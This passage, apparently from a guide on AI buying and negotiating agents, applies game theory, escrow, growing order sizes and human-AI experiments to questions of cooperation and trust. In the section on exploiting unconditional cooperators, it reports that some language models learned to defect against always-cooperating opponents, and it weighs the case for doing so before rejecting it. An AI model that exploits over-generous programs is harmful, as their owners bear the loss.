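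The threshold also rises if the counterpart might be an unconditional cooperator. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this and d is 0.9. Always defecting against an unconditional cooperator would earn 20 points more than cooperating, so the chance of tit for tat must be at least 17%, up from 6%, for cooperating to earn more than defecting. An agent that has decided never to exploit unconditional cooperators can ignore those 20 points, and its threshold drops to about 5%. An agent's willingness to exploit unconditional cooperators therefore also affects how it treats other counterparts.

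In a single encounter, d is 0 and G is −2. The counterpart has no later chance to reciprocate, so the agent never gains by cooperating, even if it is sure that the counterpart would reciprocate given the chance.

A single purchase can contain both kinds of game. A buyer and seller haggling over a bicycle may exchange ten or twenty bids, so d is high and a small concession is a reasonable bet. But payment and delivery happen only once. Even a seller who reciprocated throughout the haggling has no further reason to cooperate after being paid, unless the buyer will come back or other buyers will hear about it. The agent can therefore make a generous opening offer, but it may still need protection when it pays.

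### Starting small

A small deal lets the agent learn about the counterpart while it has little to lose. It isn't otherwise a better bet than a large deal on the same terms, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold.

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt built this into a strategy called "raise the stakes" in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (1998). It invests a little at first, invests more each time the partner matches or exceeds its last investment, and drops to the partner's level if the partner gives less. It did well in their simulations, even against partners who tried to give slightly less than they received. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied a year later that the strategy evolves into a defector. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) models partners who don't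 know whether the other would gain by betraying them. They also begin at a low level and let the stakes grow as the relationship lasts.

One objection is that a patient cheat will behave well until the stakes are large. Suppose an agent buys parts from a new supplier that wants payment in advance, and each order is worth 20% more to the principal than it costs. A $100 order gains $20 if the supplier delivers and loses $100 if the supplier keeps the money. The order is worth placing only if the chance of delivery is above 5/6, or about 83%, and the agent thinks the chance is 70%.

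The agent could place a $5 trial order before the $100 one. If cheats always keep the first payment they get, the trial exposes them at a loss of $5. An honest supplier earns the agent $21 over the two orders, so the average gain is $13.20. But if cheats deliver the $5 order and then keep the $100, the agent learns nothing from the trial and loses an average of $15.

The trouble comes from the jump between $5 and $100. Suppose the agent instead risks no more than $5 plus what it has already gained from this supplier. Its orders are then $5, $6, $7.20 and so on, each 20% larger than the last. Whenever the supplier cheats, the agent's net loss is exactly $5. The first order above $100 is the 18th, so a supplier who wants to steal that much has to deliver 17 good orders first.

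Increasing order sizes more slowly can remove a cheat's reason to wait. If the supplier makes a 10% margin on an honest order and there is an 80% chance of another order, a cheat gains by waiting only if the next order is at least 12.5% larger. Below that rate, a cheat does best by taking the first $5 and disappearing. Growing stakes are a poor way to prepare for one big purchase, though they are a good way to build a long relationship. At 12% growth, the agent needs 27 increases to get from $5 past $100, and the relationship has about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long.

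Both calculations assume that the gains from earlier orders are real. If the parts turn out faulty six months later, the agent has risked more than it thought. A cheat can also collect $5 from the agent under one name and return under another, so the agent needs to limit its total losses to strangers as well as its losses to each one.

### Exchanges that need less trust

Some arrangements change the payoffs, so that it matters less what kind of counterpart the agent has.

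In a simultaneous exchange, neither side has to concede first and wait for a response. For example, the buyer and seller of the bicycle could each privately send a price limit to a neutral program, which announces a deal at the midpoint if the limits overlap and otherwise reveals nothing. A buyer who would pay up to $200 and a seller who would accept $170 would trade at $185. Each can still gain by misstating its limit. Swapping money for goods is harder. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange without a third party they both trust.

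An escrow service can be that third party, holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Suppose that using escrow lowers a trader's score by 0.1 points and that the service cancels any deal in which only one side has paid in. Two cooperators then get 2.9 points each. An agent that pays in while its counterpart doesn't gets 0.9 instead of 0, and an agent that holds back while its counterpart pays in gets 1 instead of 5. In a single encounter, cooperating now scores higher on average than holding back if the chance that the counterpart cooperates is above 5%. Without escrow, holding back always scores higher. Escrow also removes the incentive to exploit an unconditional cooperator, since cooperating with one earns 2.9 points and holding back earns 1.

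Even with escrow, someone has to judge whether the right goods arrived in the right condition. The agent should also be the one to choose the escrow service, because a fraudster can recommend a fake one.

A reversible concession lapses if the counterpart doesn't respond. When the bicycle's price is $190 and the agent has bid $155, the agent could offer $165 on condition that the seller comes down to $175 within ten minutes. A responsive seller can accept, but if the price is scripted to drop by $10 every hour, the offer expires and the agent's bid returns to $155. The lapsed offer still shows that the agent could pay $165, so its size needs as much thought as that of a firm offer. Refundable bookings and trial periods work the same way.

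The agent will sometimes be wrong, and a spending limit caps how much it can lose when it is. The agent that mistook the hourly markdown for a series of replies lost $20. A limit on unanswered concessions wouldn't have helped, because every concession seemed to get an answer. If its principal had allowed at most $10 in raises before the first pause, it would have lost about half as much. The payment system should enforce the limit and require confirmation through a separate channel for anything above it.

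### Dealing with a known script

Once the agent is confident that it faces a fixed script, it should stop making concessions meant to produce a response. It can still ask for two bicycles instead of one, change the delivery date or supply the receipt that the refund form requires. If the price follows a timer, the agent can wait. It can also look for somebody with more authority than the script, such as a staff member who can approve an exception, and start reciprocating with that person.

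None of this takes more from the seller than the seller had already decided to give. By contrast, an agent that exploits an unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting gains two points a round by making the cooperator lose three.

### Should an agent exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Game theory seems to recommend exploiting a script that always cooperates. PrudentBot is designed to defect against CooperateBot, and several language models learned to defect against an opponent that always cooperated. The agent's principal is paying for results, and an agent that declines the script's benefits gives up its principal's money to be kind to a program that has no feelings. The script's owner may also have intended the generosity. A shop that gives every visitor a $10 voucher wants people to use it and hasn't asked anyone to pay full price out of courtesy.

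But a person is often behind the program. The Wall Street Journal's shopkeeping agent gave away a PlayStation 5 that somebody had paid for. When a generous program belongs to a small business, the owner loses the three points a round and may not find out until the end of the month.

Courts sometimes side with a script's owner, but the decision can depend on what the other party knew. In 2017, a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led it to execute trades with software from a firm called B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed and reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this broke its contract. Quoine had argued that the trades rested on a mistake, but the majority considered whether B2C2's programmer had known of that mistake and found that he had not. An agent built on a language model might write in its reasoning that a price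 must be an error and then place a large order, which would make it harder for its principal to argue that the mistake was unknown.

The agent may also have mistaken a grim trigger player for an unconditional cooperator. If those are the only possibilities and d is 0.9, exploitation gains 20 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 16 against grim trigger, as in the earlier probe example. Exploitation therefore has the higher expected score once the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 44%. The risk of error is a good reason to hold back early on, but a selfish agent with solid evidence could dismiss it.

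The agent could less easily dismiss the effect on observers. Suppose a conditional cooperator sees the agent exploit an unconditional cooperator and refuses to cooperate with the agent afterwards. A relationship that would have been worth 30 points is now worth 10, which cancels everything the agent gained from the exploitation. The observer also can't easily check the agent's excuse, because it has only seen the agent defect against a counterpart that had done nothing wrong. This is a particular problem for agents from a large developer, because one agent's behavior may affect how sellers treat them all.

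The remaining objection applies whatever the consequences for the agent. A lawyer or an estate agent works for a client but can't defraud the other side on the client's behalf. Having a principal gives an agent a goal but doesn't cancel what it owes to everyone else. People who think an agent owes nothing to a program can still accept this argument if they think it owes something to the program's owner.

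These arguments don't all apply to every generous script. An agent can sort the cases by asking whether the owner would object on learning exactly what the agent had done. Few sellers would mind a buyer who waited for the next markdown or used a voucher once, but most would object to one who noticed that the voucher code never expired and used it 400 times. The test isn't perfect, because an owner might also object to fair bargaining, but it separates a policy from a fault better than asking whether the counterpart can respond.

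### How people treat cooperative machines

People have faced the same choice in experiments, with a machine as the cooperative party. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises one of the best-known results, from a 2021 study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues. In games played only once and without communication, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, so mistrust can't explain why they cooperated with it less. They also felt less guilty about exploiting it.

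In repeated games, a machine can respond to its partner's moves, but an earlier experiment found that this didn't overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with a known bot. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes a program that played 50 rounds of a similar game with each participant. When it posed as a person, it got more cooperation than real people did. When participants knew it was a bot, it got less cooperation than a human did, although cooperating would have served them better. Telling participants that people did better when they treated the bot as a human had no effect.

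Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment used a partner that could talk. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Of these, some could not communicate with the model, some could chat with it before each game, and others could chat with it before every round. A further group chatted before every round with another participant instead.

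| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another participant | Before every round | About 77% |

The model behaved much like tit for tat. It opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of games, whether or not it could chat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. The model then usually retaliated, often until the end of the game.

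With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, participants in this experiment should have opened with cooperation if they thought there was at least a 27% chance that the model played tit for tat. But Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants without chat played always defect. The model didn't cooperate unconditionally. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns an average of 105 points a game and cooperating earns 150, so these participants were mostly lowering their own scores.

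With chat, people cooperated slightly more with the model than with each other, but the gap was on the edge of statistical significance and faded in later games. It is also a little hard to interpret because the human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds to chat, while people playing the model had 120. The safer conclusion is that the usual reluctance to cooperate with machines didn't appear once the machine could talk. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people would have cooperated more with a silent human than with the silent model.

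Anwar and Georgalos also estimate that, among people who could chat before every round, 40% cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Tit for tat was the most common strategy between humans but did not appear against the model. However, the two strategies are hard to tell apart in these games because only 16% of the rounds with the model came after a defection, and a player using either strategy would cooperate in the other rounds. Anwar and Georgalos also note this limitation.

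For an agent dealing with a person, the practical result is that one conversation before the first move did nearly all the work. An agent can state at the outset that it will cooperate and what it will do if the other side doesn't. It should then do so. In the games with the model, players who announced conditional cooperation followed through in 94% to 98% of the cases that tested it, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. (These figures combine the people and the model.)

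People also care whether there is a person behind the machine, though less consistently than the argument about owners would suggest. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants divided 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based AI agent. The two sides took turns proposing a split, up to three times, and delay reduced what each could earn. Proposers offered less to the AI than to a human.

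In one version, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily and reached agreements sooner, but they did not offer it significantly more. Fu and colleagues suggest that the strong advantage of proposing first left little room for generosity, whereas somebody who rejects an offer can see directly that another person will lose money. An owner whose agent negotiates with the public might therefore get some consideration, mainly from people deciding whether to walk away, by telling them that a person bears the losses.

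### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build agents have written down how they want their models to treat others. Neither of the two best-known documents makes decent treatment depend on what the principal stands to gain.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that aren't its principals if they are courteous in return. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion once they show ill intent. Claude should be honest however the other agent behaves, but its courtesy is a little like tit for tat, in that it starts friendly and responds to bad behaviour.

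OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people an action affects and following the relevant social and professional norms. The owner of an over-generous script is one of those people, so care would seem to extend to the owner even though the script has no interests.

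The Spec's chain of command determines which instructions the model should follow. Those instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, but not from a seller's agent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the old version. But the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk.

Mowshowitz picks out two rules that bear on exploitation. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, so an agent forbidden to lie to a seller should not have a subagent do it. A model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model might take an opponent that always cooperates for a test, but under this rule it should still consider what happens to whoever is on the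 other side.

Neither document guarantees how an agent will behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Both documents also leave most of the bargaining to judgement, so an agent can be honest and considerate without knowing whether to raise its bid by $5.

### Courtesy, honesty, concessions and trust

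Deciding how much to offer is easier if the agent separates four things that people often lump together as cooperation. Only one of them should wait for evidence that the counterpart is responsive.

An agent can be courteous before it knows whether its counterpart is responsive. Courtesy takes almost no effort, and a person may read the messages, now or later. In the MIT competition, agents with warm prompts also reached more deals, but it would be a mistake to expect a price cut in return for courtesy.

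An agent should also be honest before it knows whether its counterpart is responsive, because honesty shouldn't depend on being treated well. An agent that lies only to scripts will sometimes mistake a person for a script and lie to them. The agent can be honest without disclosing everything. It can decline to reveal that its principal would pay $200, but it shouldn't claim that $160 is the limit. Withholding such information is especially sensible with a stranger, whether that stranger is a person or software.

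While the agent is unsure whether its counterpart is responsive, it can still make a small first concession just to get something back. The formula at the start of this section often justifies one on slim odds, and the agent can't run a test without varying its conduct. Later concessions of this kind should wait, as should any that are too large to lose. A concession worth making for its own sake, such as paying a fair price for a bicycle the principal wants today, doesn't depend on responsiveness.

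Trusting a counterpart, meaning relying on it when it could do real damage, requires different evidence from judging whether it is responsive. A responsive counterpart may be an attacker who matches every increase in the agent's offer, while a ticket machine that has delivered 10,000 tickets is safe to put money into even though it will never respond to kindness. Before paying in advance or sharing private data, the agent should check whether the counterpart has met its commitments when the stakes were similar, who would be accountable if it didn't, and how much the agent could recover.
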